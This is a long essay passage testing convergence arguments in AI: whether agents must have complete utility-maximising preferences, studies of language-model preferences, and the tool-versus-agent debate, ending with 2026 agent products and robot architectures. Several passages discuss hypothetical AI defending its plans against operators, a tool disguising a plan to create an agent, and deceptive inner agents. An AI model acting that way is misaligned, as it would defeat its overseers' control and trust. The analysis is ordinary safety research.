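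No single utility function can represent this gap, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, but A+ must have more than A. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from one standard set of conditions leaves a set of expected-utility functions instead of one.

The agent can lose a dollar by swapping A+ for B and then B for A. Unlike the cyclic agent, it never had to make either swap, because in each case it prefers neither item to the other. It could avoid the loss by following a rule Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the agent has given up A+ for B, it refuses A and keeps B.

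Thornley also argues that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose it did, so that the agent has turned down A+, the rule forbids A, and the only other option is C, which is worse than A. Then C is also worse than A+, so both remaining options are worse than the one the agent turned down. An agent that looked ahead would have kept A+. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own choices.

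The rule doesn't complete the agent's preferences. If someone offers it only the egg and the album tomorrow, it can take either, and adding a dollar to the egg still needn't make it prefer the egg.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result. An agent that compares whole plans, and never picks one when a strictly better one is available, avoids sure losses and doesn't miss sure gains, even when it is uncertain what will happen. Petersen also considers whether a long series of choices could gradually close the gaps in the agent's preferences. If options appear that the agent never imagined, its earlier choices can rule some of them out. But if the options fall into groups, such as eggs and albums, and the agent can compare options only within a group, the number of options left open never falls below the number of groups.

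### Binding oneself to complete preferences

John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences needn't cost an agent anything. He changed his mind, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such an agent would do better by committing itself to complete preferences. In their example, David and John share a pizza and accept a swap only if both of them like it. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

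| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni, so David's utilities add up to 210 and John's to 120.

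They could both do better with a contract. John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average they still have anchovy on 60 evenings, but the 30 mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings. David's total rises to 240 and John's to 150.

In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley pointed out that the loss comes from judging each swap on its own. A pair that compares whole sequences of trades can reject any sequence that is worse for one of them and no better for the other. It would then make the profitable swaps without a contract. If the pair can't see that better trades are coming, it won't know it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Wentworth answered that real agents look ahead without knowing exactly which trades they will be offered. Thornley responded that they can treat an uncertain future trade as a lottery and apply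 the same rule.

Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer or the training process might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences. That would be a reason to expect complete preferences in agents produced that way, but it differs from the original argument, in which the agent changes its own preferences to avoid losses.

Wentworth also has a point about behaviour, because a utility maximiser could make the pair's new pattern of swaps if it gave mushroom 4, pepperoni 7 and anchovy 7, which is twice David's utility plus John's. More generally, if the pair can choose between plans at random, any plan that they can't both improve on maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. But the weights aren't fixed in advance. If the anchovy gets slightly better, the maximiser with these numbers will always keep it, while the pair can go on tossing the coin.

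In comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that an agent which chooses a plan still completes its preferences, only at the start. Petersen answered that an agent choosing between A, A+ and B might pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so it never came to prefer B. The disagreement matters for safety because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build agents that won't spend resources to influence when people shut them down. Wentworth worries that such an agent might defend its plan against its operators once it has settled on one. Petersen replied that other parts of Thornley's proposal are meant to prevent this.

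### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy always gets 1, the highest possible score. In this sense, a robot that only twitches is a utility maximiser, and so is the agent that paid $99 to end up with the A it started with. If Y includes these agents, X was already an instance of Y and needed no repair.

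Language models have a similar representation built in. A model gives every possible next token a score and picks one at random, favouring high scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this is equivalent to adding random noise to each score and picking the token with the highest total. So on any single prompt, every such model maximises a noisy utility, whatever it has learned. Buchanan and Foster then test whether the utilities stay the same when the set of options changes.

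One way to make the claim rule something out is to let utility depend only on what the agent ends up with. The agent that went round in circles then isn't a maximiser. But then someone has to show that advanced AI will care only about end results. A chess program can play far better than any human while considering only legal moves, and an agent could also care about keeping promises or obeying the law. In a comment on Thornley's post, Shah says that arguments about AI risk need separate reasons to expect goal-directed AI, and that plausible ones exist. Bales similarly suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that working out what goals an AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than formally modelling its decision procedure.

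Another way to test the claim is to fit a utility function to some of an agent's choices and check whether it predicts choices not used in the fitting. Researchers can run this test on language models.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The rate was below 1% in the largest models, whereas random choices would make a quarter of all triples cycles. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the models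 answered open questions in their own words, the largest chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

These results are good evidence of order in the models' choices, but they can't establish completeness. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap. Combining the results from both orders of presentation can also hide a bias, because a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent.

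Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair of seven moral principles. They tested each model at six levels of severity and kept the two orders of presenting the violations separate, which gave 60 sets of choices. Of these, 36 fitted a single ranking, but in only 8 did the model follow that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

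Still, 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. If a coin toss decided the favoured option in each of the 21 pairs, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. Wasson and colleagues also tested the models without letting them reason first, which may have made them look less consistent than they are in normal use.

Averaging can also create cycles. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random each time: A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young think something like this happens in real models (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026). They tested seven models on four tasks and found inconsistencies that a single ranking with independent random noise couldn't explain, even with the wording and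 order held fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better. But some models also needed several rankings to compare the populations of US cities, which have correct answers, so the mixture may partly reflect uncertain knowledge instead of competing values. Wasson and colleagues also tested for a mixture, and only 13 of their 60 sets were consistent with one.

How consistently models choose seems to depend on the kind of choice. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments described by two numbers, the expected return and the risk. The models' choices were nearly or perfectly transitive. But moving an option within the menu could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other.

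In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) came closest to running the test with the extra dollar. They wrote seven versions of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as it improved. Pass rates ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model set-ups, with an average of 59.5%. The models could generally tell which version was better, since they picked the better one 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly.

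Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently pass more comparisons. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6%, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, passed 60.0%. Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered it for GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The test is strict in that a single small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, but a model that ignores the improvements passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, though its choices barely changed on average as the outcomes improved. Some of the failures may not be contradictions, because an agent with a preferential gap can choose A over B and then B over A+ without contradicting itself.

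A utility function that predicts a model's choices well may not predict its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used Mazeika's method to fit utilities to seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

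Simply urging the models to try hard produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better work. They also responded to some consequences. Their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, which would be hard to explain if they just doubted that the sponsor existed. At least in these tasks, the fitted utilities described how the models answered questions about outcomes, not what they worked towards.

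### Which parts are forced, and what they imply about architecture

An agent that minds losses and can be offered the relevant trades has to avoid acting on cyclic preferences. It doesn't have to complete its preferences, because Thornley's rule and Petersen's plans prevent the losses while leaving them incomplete. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions depend on completeness, so they fail without it. The claim that the agent becomes an expected-utility maximiser is therefore much stronger than the threat of losses can support. Training or market competition might still favour agents that pursue a single goal, but that forecast needs its own evidence.

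Even an agent that meets all four conditions needn't have any particular architecture. The theorem shows only that its preferences *can be represented* by a utility function. Suppose an agent chooses between bets that it can only win or lose, and it wants to win. Maximising expected utility then means taking the bet with the better chance of winning. A device can do this by comparing two percentages or looking up the right answer in a table, without storing a utility, multiplying anything or planning ahead.

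To learn whether a system contains something like a utility function, researchers have to look inside it. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict the fitted utilities. The probes became more accurate as the models got larger, which is evidence that those models contain the information, but not that they use it to choose. A safety method that finds and edits a model's utilities depends on this kind of evidence, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't provide.

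## Testing the claim that competition turns tools into agents

The threat of avoidable losses is a weak reason to expect AI systems to become expected-utility maximisers. Competition may be a better reason to expect them to become agents of some kind. According to this convergence argument, a tool that only gives answers will be slower and less capable than an agent that takes actions itself. Developers who want to keep up would therefore have to fix the tool, and on this argument every fix that works turns it into an agent.

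The argument often runs together three claims:

- Agents get built, because enough people want them.
- Tools cannot survive, because agents beat them wherever it matters.
- Tools are unsafe, so sticking to them wouldn't protect anyone.

Any of these could be true without the others. Cars got built, for example, and trains survived.

### Displaying the plan or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the tool proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. He described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would do best by some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it to a person, along with its likely results and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible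 routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore.

Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so Karnofsky thought a tool should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. He also answered three reasons for expecting an agent. If an AI has to improve itself, the process can stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. If it needs more data, it can explain what to collect and why. If someone builds an agent to win a race for power, the remedy is security against reckless builders, who would probably ignore any theory of safe agents too.

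Yudkowsky replied later that year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a tool and an agent would look much more alike inside than outside, because both need a model of the world, a way to search for plans and some representation of what the user wants. He also thought the display step was much harder than it seemed. A chess computer that recommends a pawn move can justify it only with a tree of billions of move sequences. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

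Requiring the system to make its plans understandable creates another problem. The system then has to choose its words by their effect on the reader, which is already a kind of action, even if it only ever displays text. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system reports that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, so the report comes true and he spends nothing on treatment.

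Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that makes suggestions because it's the part they see.

If Yudkowsky is right about the internals, the convergence claim is easier to believe but less informative. Turning a tool into an agent may take only a short program that queries the tool for the best action, carries it out, and repeats. Someone would very likely write one. But "agent" would then describe how the system's output is connected to the world, so predicting that AI will be agentic would reveal little about the rest of its architecture.

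### Waiting for a person

The fullest case for convergence comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of his two main arguments is that people are slow. If people take a share h of the time in a process, and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions. Making the software 10 times as fast then makes the whole system only 1.8 times as fast, and no improvement to the software can more than double the system's speed.

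The pressure to remove the person also grows as the software improves. Suppose an assistant takes nine minutes to prepare a booking and its user takes one minute to check it. Dropping the check makes the process 11% faster. If the assistant becomes 100 times as fast, it takes 5.4 seconds, and dropping the check makes the process 12 times as fast.

People can also become a source of mistakes. Gwern describes chess contests in which humans worked with programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves. Later they picked among moves the programs suggested, and by around 2007 human errors, including slips with the mouse, increasingly decided games.

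This argument is strong for trading and chess, where decisions are frequent and quick, but weak where human approval takes up little of the total time. If a tool suggests a drug and a doctor spends an hour deciding whether to start a two-year trial, a competitor gains almost nothing by leaving out the doctor. A person can also approve a 50-step plan once instead of approving each step. So the need for speed pushes developers to require fewer approvals, but often not to eliminate them.

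### Choosing what to compute

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, even at answering questions. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and what to look up. His examples include attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, training methods that pick the most useful data, and medical trials that can often stop after a fraction of the usual number of patients because researchers review the results as they come in.

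Choosing each step based on earlier results can save a great deal of work. Suppose one of a pipe's 1,024 sections is leaking, and a test at any joint shows which side the leak is on. Someone who chooses joints this way needs 10 tests, while someone who has to list the joints in advance must test all 1,023 to be sure of finding the leak.

But a tool can also make these choices, by naming a joint, waiting for a technician to test it, and then naming the next. This also takes 10 tests, plus the technician's time. The number of tests falls from 1,023 to 10 because each choice adapts to earlier results, and adapting doesn't require acting without a person. Gwern's first argument still applies to the technician's time, but that concerns speed, not intelligence.

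Gwern therefore uses "agent" in two senses. When he writes about markets, an agent is a system that acts on the world without waiting for people. When he writes about intelligence, choosing which part of a sentence to attend to counts as an action, so every transformer is already an agent, even one that only answers questions about train times. Gwern would reply that there is no sharp boundary between controlling a computation and controlling its surroundings, and he's right that systems can fall between the two. But a designer can still let a system direct its own attention while forbidding it to make purchases, and Karnofsky was proposing a restriction on outside actions like purchases.

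Some choices need access to the world. A system that learns by running thousands of quick experiments would lose a lot if a person had to start each one. Gwern's argument is strongest here, and it supports letting a system run those experiments, which is a much narrower permission than letting it act generally. Karnofsky similarly expected people to stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once those had proved reliable.

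### An agent can always decline to act

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can limit itself to communicating, as a tool does, so it can match the tool when actions don't help and can do better when they do. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must operate long enough for the gains from trying things out to outweigh the losses.

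The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have to use whatever their training produces. Suppose a tool chooses among 10 answers, and an agent chooses among the same 10 answers plus 990 useless actions. Trying every option once takes 10 trials for the tool and 1,000 for the agent. With only 100 trials, the agent may well end up worse, even though it has all of the tool's options.

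The argument also leaves out what the agent costs to run, and it assumes that the agent can detect when an action is a mistake. Suppose a person checks each action before it happens, and the check costs $1 of their time. If the system makes a harmful mistake in 2% of tasks and the person would catch 80% of those, the check prevents a mistake in 1.6% of tasks, so it's worth doing when a mistake costs more than $62.50. On these numbers, it's worth checking before the system buys a nonrefundable $400 ticket, but not before it unsubscribes someone from a mailing list. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the threshold rises to $625, and checking the ticket purchase is no longer worthwhile.

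A perfect agent would ask for help exactly when it should, but a real one might not recognise those cases, because the flaw that causes a mistake may also keep the agent from noticing it. So competition favours agents in more and more tasks as they become reliable, while tools remain in use longest where mistakes do the most harm.

The convergence claim is trivial if agents include systems that only communicate, because a tool is then already an agent. The claim is substantive only if Y excludes systems that always wait for a person. But then those systems are no longer a special case of Y, and the proof doesn't show that anyone has to abandon them.

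### When the best plan is an agent

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a route from tool to agent that doesn't depend on competitors. In *Tools want to become agents*, he supposes that people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. The AI itself is one of those resources, and may be the most powerful of them, so for almost any goal the best plan might be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A plan that doesn't openly include this step could still have that result as a side effect, or could get people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

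A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to do a finite task and stop would stop. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. That's correct, but someone has to accept the plan before there is an agent. People could also ask for the best plan that human staff can carry out, which rules out a plan to build an agent unless the tool disguises it. Armstrong thinks a tool might do that if its programming gave it preferences about what happens next, but Karnofsky's tool has no such preferences. The argument does show that people can create an agent by following a tool's plan, and that reading its plans carefully matters.

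Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from repeatedly making a tool slightly more agentic when each step seems like a good idea at the time. This process requires no scheming by the tool, and it's closer to what has happened to chatbots. People let them search the web, then run code, and then use email accounts.

### What could keep tools in use

In reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that tools and agents specialise, though he doesn't dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a model to predict a fixed body of data. He compares the resulting predictor to a forklift. He estimated that training the predictor took 99.9% of the computing that went into GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. A light adapter then made it useful as a chatbot.

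That percentage is out of date, because developers have since put far more of their computing into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding actions that turn out well. The percentage also matters less than it seems to, because a small part can be essential, as a steering wheel is to a car. If an adapter that takes little computing to train is enough to turn a predictor into an agent, Barak's picture supports the forecast that agents will be built. It counts against Gwern's separate claim that a system has to act in the world to become highly intelligent.

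Law and liability can also keep a person in charge. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Airliners, for example, still carry human pilots, even though autopilots do most of the flying and Gwern doubts that the pilots still make flights safer on balance. He gives military drones as an example where human control did not last. The Pentagon had promised to keep a person in the decision to fire, but by 2019, he writes, its papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

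Regulators can inspect a few thousand airlines, each with a lot to lose, but they can't easily inspect everyone who connects a language model to an email account. Liability may work better there, because a company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to make the agent ask before risking an expensive one. In the example of the $400 ticket, the company would want the agent to check first even if customers were too impatient to ask for that.

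### AI services

Three research proposals try to get most of the benefits of advanced AI without a general-purpose agent. The oldest is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler expected AI to develop as a large collection of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and some services develop new ones. Together they could do anything people want done, with no single system pursuing a goal of its own.

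Critics say that joining the services together brings agency back. They argue that a customer who wants a company run doesn't want 500 separate answers, and that a system that handles the whole job can avoid delays and miscommunication between its parts. Drexler answers that even large jobs can be divided into bounded ones. Some services can propose plans, others can look for faults in them, and people can choose among the plans. He accepts agents for particular tasks but argues that a single general agent would add no valuable ability that the services lack.

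OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, suggest that both sides were partly right. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a router that sends different Dots tasks to different models, so that a cheaper model can handle some of them. This resembles Drexler's division of labour, but to the user the result is still an agent. OpenAI also plans a background mode that would make Dots always available, and the less clearly a job ends, the less it resembles one of Drexler's bounded tasks. Since a modular system can still act as an agent, modularity alone doesn't secure the safety Drexler hoped for, which has to come from the limits on each task.

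### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its two main parts are a world model, which produces possible explanations of the data, each with a probability, and an inference system, which uses those explanations to answer questions. Neither part chooses actions to bring about a result in the world. Scientists could use Scientist AI to form hypotheses, and developers could use it to check agents.

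Used as a check, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. No person has to approve anything, so Gwern's argument about human delay doesn't apply. The threshold has to be very strict, though. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 31%. A stricter threshold also blocks more harmless actions, which gives competitors a reason to loosen it.

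Agency could return through the effects of a system's predictions. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system scored on the accuracy of such forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. The designers propose training the system to explain observations, without rewarding it for what its answers cause, and asking it what would happen in a hypothetical world where nobody acts on its answer.

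Agency could also return through the user, who might repeatedly ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal and have a program carry it out. Training the predictor honestly doesn't prevent this; preventing it requires controlling who can use the predictor and what they connect it to. Any sufficiently good question-answering system could be used the same way, so this objection shows that someone could build an agent from Scientist AI, but not that Scientist AI has to be made into an agent to work.

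Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't compare a working system with agents on accuracy or cost. It is therefore still unknown how much less capable the design would be than an agent, and an argument from competition can't settle that in advance.

### Imitating people

The most detailed safety case is for imitation learning, which trains a system to predict what a person would do in each situation. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, so training an imitator to be indistinguishable from people makes catastrophe less likely.

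They then answer six arguments to the contrary. Most of these say that an agent could arise inside the imitator and take over its behaviour:

| Argument | How the danger is said to return | Cohen and Hutter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and the part that decides seeks control of the world to predict better | That part has no reason to believe its choices affect anything outside the computation |
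| Cartesian demon | The imitator takes seriously the idea that outside beings are sending its data, and copies the "mistakes" they plant | Simpler explanations fit the same data |
| Simplicity of optimality | "Achieve this goal" is simpler than "achieve it as a person would", so the imitator learns the simpler rule | People's actions are easy to tell from perfect ones, and a good predictor has to fit them all |
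| Character destiny | The imitator decides it is continuing a story about an AI that takes over | A human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the continuation contains no plan that works |
| Rational subroutine | Imitating people who plan requires a planner inside | The planner's output is only data, and nothing carries it out |
| Deceptive alignment | An inner agent imitates well during training, then pursues its own goal after release | Training should replace an inner agent that adds nothing to accuracy |

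An inner agent that directs attention, for example, needs some model of what its choices do. During training, it has seen those choices affect only the computation it belongs to. A model in which their effects end there explains everything the agent has seen, and is simpler than one in which they also reach the rest of the world. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would settle on the simpler model and never consider taking control.

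The answer to the rational-subroutine argument is the most convincing. To imitate someone who is planning to have computers made, a system may have to work out which emails that person would send. It can do this without sending them, and it needs the inner plan only to predict the person's next action.

Several of the other answers depend on what training is likely to find, and Cohen and Hutter say their reply on deceptive alignment isn't "a knockdown argument". The claim that inner choices have had no visible effects also weakens as training data includes text written after the release of earlier models, because that text shows what happened when people acted on those models' outputs. No human has ever controlled humanity, but that is little evidence about whether a million fast copies of one could, because the group could behave differently from any individual even if each copy were a perfect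 imitation.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a system that imitates people would be safe because it acts like a person. Even if they are right, such a system is an agent rather than a tool by the definition used here, since a system that imitates someone at a keyboard will send emails if its outputs go to a real keyboard. The competitive objection to imitators also differs from the objection to tools. A pure imitator is trained to do what people do, but customers may want better than that, and developers use reinforcement learning to provide it. Cohen and Hutter's case doesn't cover the resulting system, because its training no longer aims only at resembling people.

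### The 2012 predictions and the products of 2026

Karnofsky's default picture seemed right for about a decade. The first widely used systems with broad abilities were chatbots, which answered questions and left people to act. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one participant credited Karnofsky with foreseeing this but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because developers were racing to make the new models agentic. A commenter on another forum, where the same question was posted, thought both camps were fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected but was "extremely non-agentic".

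Companies now sell AI agents that can act for their users. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. OpenAI's Dots, also introduced in September, can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. SpaceX's Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by November, according to Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026).

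Running costs held these products back at first, as the weaknesses of the superset proof would suggest. Elon Musk called Grok Bot's costs "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and Dots, each of which has its own cloud computer, were available only on a $100-a-month plan. At the start of November an OpenAI executive said that a wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency, but on December 2 the company opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports OpenAI's claim that one of its new models costs about a seventh as much as the original on harder everyday tasks. Companies also expect agents to bring in money. Mark Zuckerberg thinks Muse will earn more revenue per user than Meta's apps, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

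Yudkowsky and Gwern were right that AI development would move toward agents, and at least partly right about why, since companies are building agents on purpose because customers want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour even when nobody asks for it. That may also be true, but sales of Dots and Muse aren't evidence for it, because people asked for agent-like behaviour in those products.

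Whether tools are disappearing is a different matter. The best data come from Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, who compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. Their figures are for the four weeks to June 11, 2026, and the last column gives Codex's share of all the tokens that the two products generated:

| Active users of either product | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
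|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

Agents account for a large share of the tokens in business use but a small share of the users, because they write so much. Either measure alone could therefore mislead a reader about how widely businesses use agents. Among individuals, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens there as the average active user did in ChatGPT, and within organisations the ratio was about 10.

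PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports that agents use nearly five times as many tokens as people do on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens come from stored prompts that the models process again. Without those, the agents' total is at most about three-quarters of people's total. Token counts also don't measure how useful the work was or how many decisions people handed over to agents.

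The uses of ChatGPT and Codex also overlap. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool, such as web search, while about 40% of Codex turns used none. Some ChatGPT use is therefore mildly agentic, and some Codex use is ordinary question-answering. The data end before Dots and Muse came out, so the share of individuals who use some kind of agent must be higher now.

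The strongest support for the claim that tools can't survive comes from OpenAI's own staff, who have no limits on use, know the models well, and have almost entirely switched to agents. Johnston and colleagues suggest that this may be what adoption looks like once the obstacles are gone. They may be right, but these staff build the product and work largely on computers. A nurse or a judge faces other obstacles, including the law, that cheaper computing won't remove. Demand for answers is also still large. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's, and OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* suggests that as of June many organisations were still using simple chat assistants. Dots are a feature within ChatGPT, so the same customer can ask for a list of flights on Monday and have an agent book one on Tuesday. Karnofsky was right that the last step, in this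 case the booking, can be separated from the rest, even though companies now sell AI that works either way.

These figures don't measure whether tools are safe. Chatbots mislead people, although Karnofsky expected that a tool would have no reason to. They often do so without anything like a plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions models that make up an answer even when told to say "I don't know". People can also give up their role in a decision without any change to the software. Gwern points out that drivers who all follow the same navigation app can make traffic worse, although the app controls no cars and each driver is free to ignore it.

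A tool stays safe when the person using it can tell a bad answer from a good one, and that depends more on the task than on the architecture. A mathematician can run a suggested proof through a proof checker before relying on it. A doctor with Yudkowsky's DNA sequence can't tell what the protein will do by reading the sequence, and needs laboratory tests before giving the protein to anyone.

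## Learning from cases where separate teams reached the same design

Some convergence claims are old enough to check against what engineers later built. In other cases, several teams arrived at similar designs although nobody had predicted that they would. The problem may have required such a design, but the similarity could also come from copying, shared hardware or shared training data.

### Robots with three layers

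In the mid-1980s, most researchers thought a mobile robot should turn its sensor readings into a world model, make a plan and then carry it out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes problems with this approach. The world could change during planning. An unexpected result from one step could make later steps inappropriate, and researchers sometimes had to chase a robot to press its emergency stop button.

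Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, used no plans. It wired together small finite-state machines and let higher layers override signals in lower ones. Robots built this way moved much faster, but they had trouble with more complicated tasks. The most ambitious, Herbert, was built to fetch soda cans in an office, but Gat knew of no record of it completing the task flawlessly. Two later robots with a different layered design, Tooth and Rocky III, collected small objects reliably, but changing their task meant rewriting their control program.

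Around 1990, Jonathan Connell, Peter Bonasso and Gat each arrived at a similar solution with three parts:

- A controller runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall, and remembers almost nothing.
- A sequencer chooses which loop to run next and remembers what has happened so far.
- A deliberator does slow work that involves prediction or search, such as planning a route.

In a 1993 contest, Gat's robot Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze. It had a map but not its position on the map. Its controller followed the walls, its sequencer recorded the turns, and its deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one location fitted. Alfred was the only robot to finish, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby because it had no sensor that could detect one.

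Gat asked whether the three parts were necessary or a coincidence. He thought there was a good reason for them, since some algorithms keep no memory, some remember the past and some predict the future. But he based the design on experience with robots rather than on a theory, and it depends on planning being slow. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels five metres during ten seconds of planning. If planning took a twentieth of a second, it would travel only 2.5 centimetres. Gat accepted that a fast enough planner could go inside the controller, which would bring back the older design.

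If its planner is slow, a robot in a changing environment needs a component that can react before the planner finishes. That requirement doesn't determine how many layers the design has or which layer controls the others. In Bonasso's system, 3T, the planner gives the sequencer plans to carry out, while in Gat's, ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls when the planner runs. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp describe an emerging consensus that robots need both planning and reaction, but they also list open problems in combining the two.

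The teams weren't completely independent either. Connell built his sequencer on subsumption, but Gat built his on a system from James Firby's 1989 thesis, which already described a three-layer architecture. Bonasso's group started with a different system and later adopted Firby's.

### The common model of cognition

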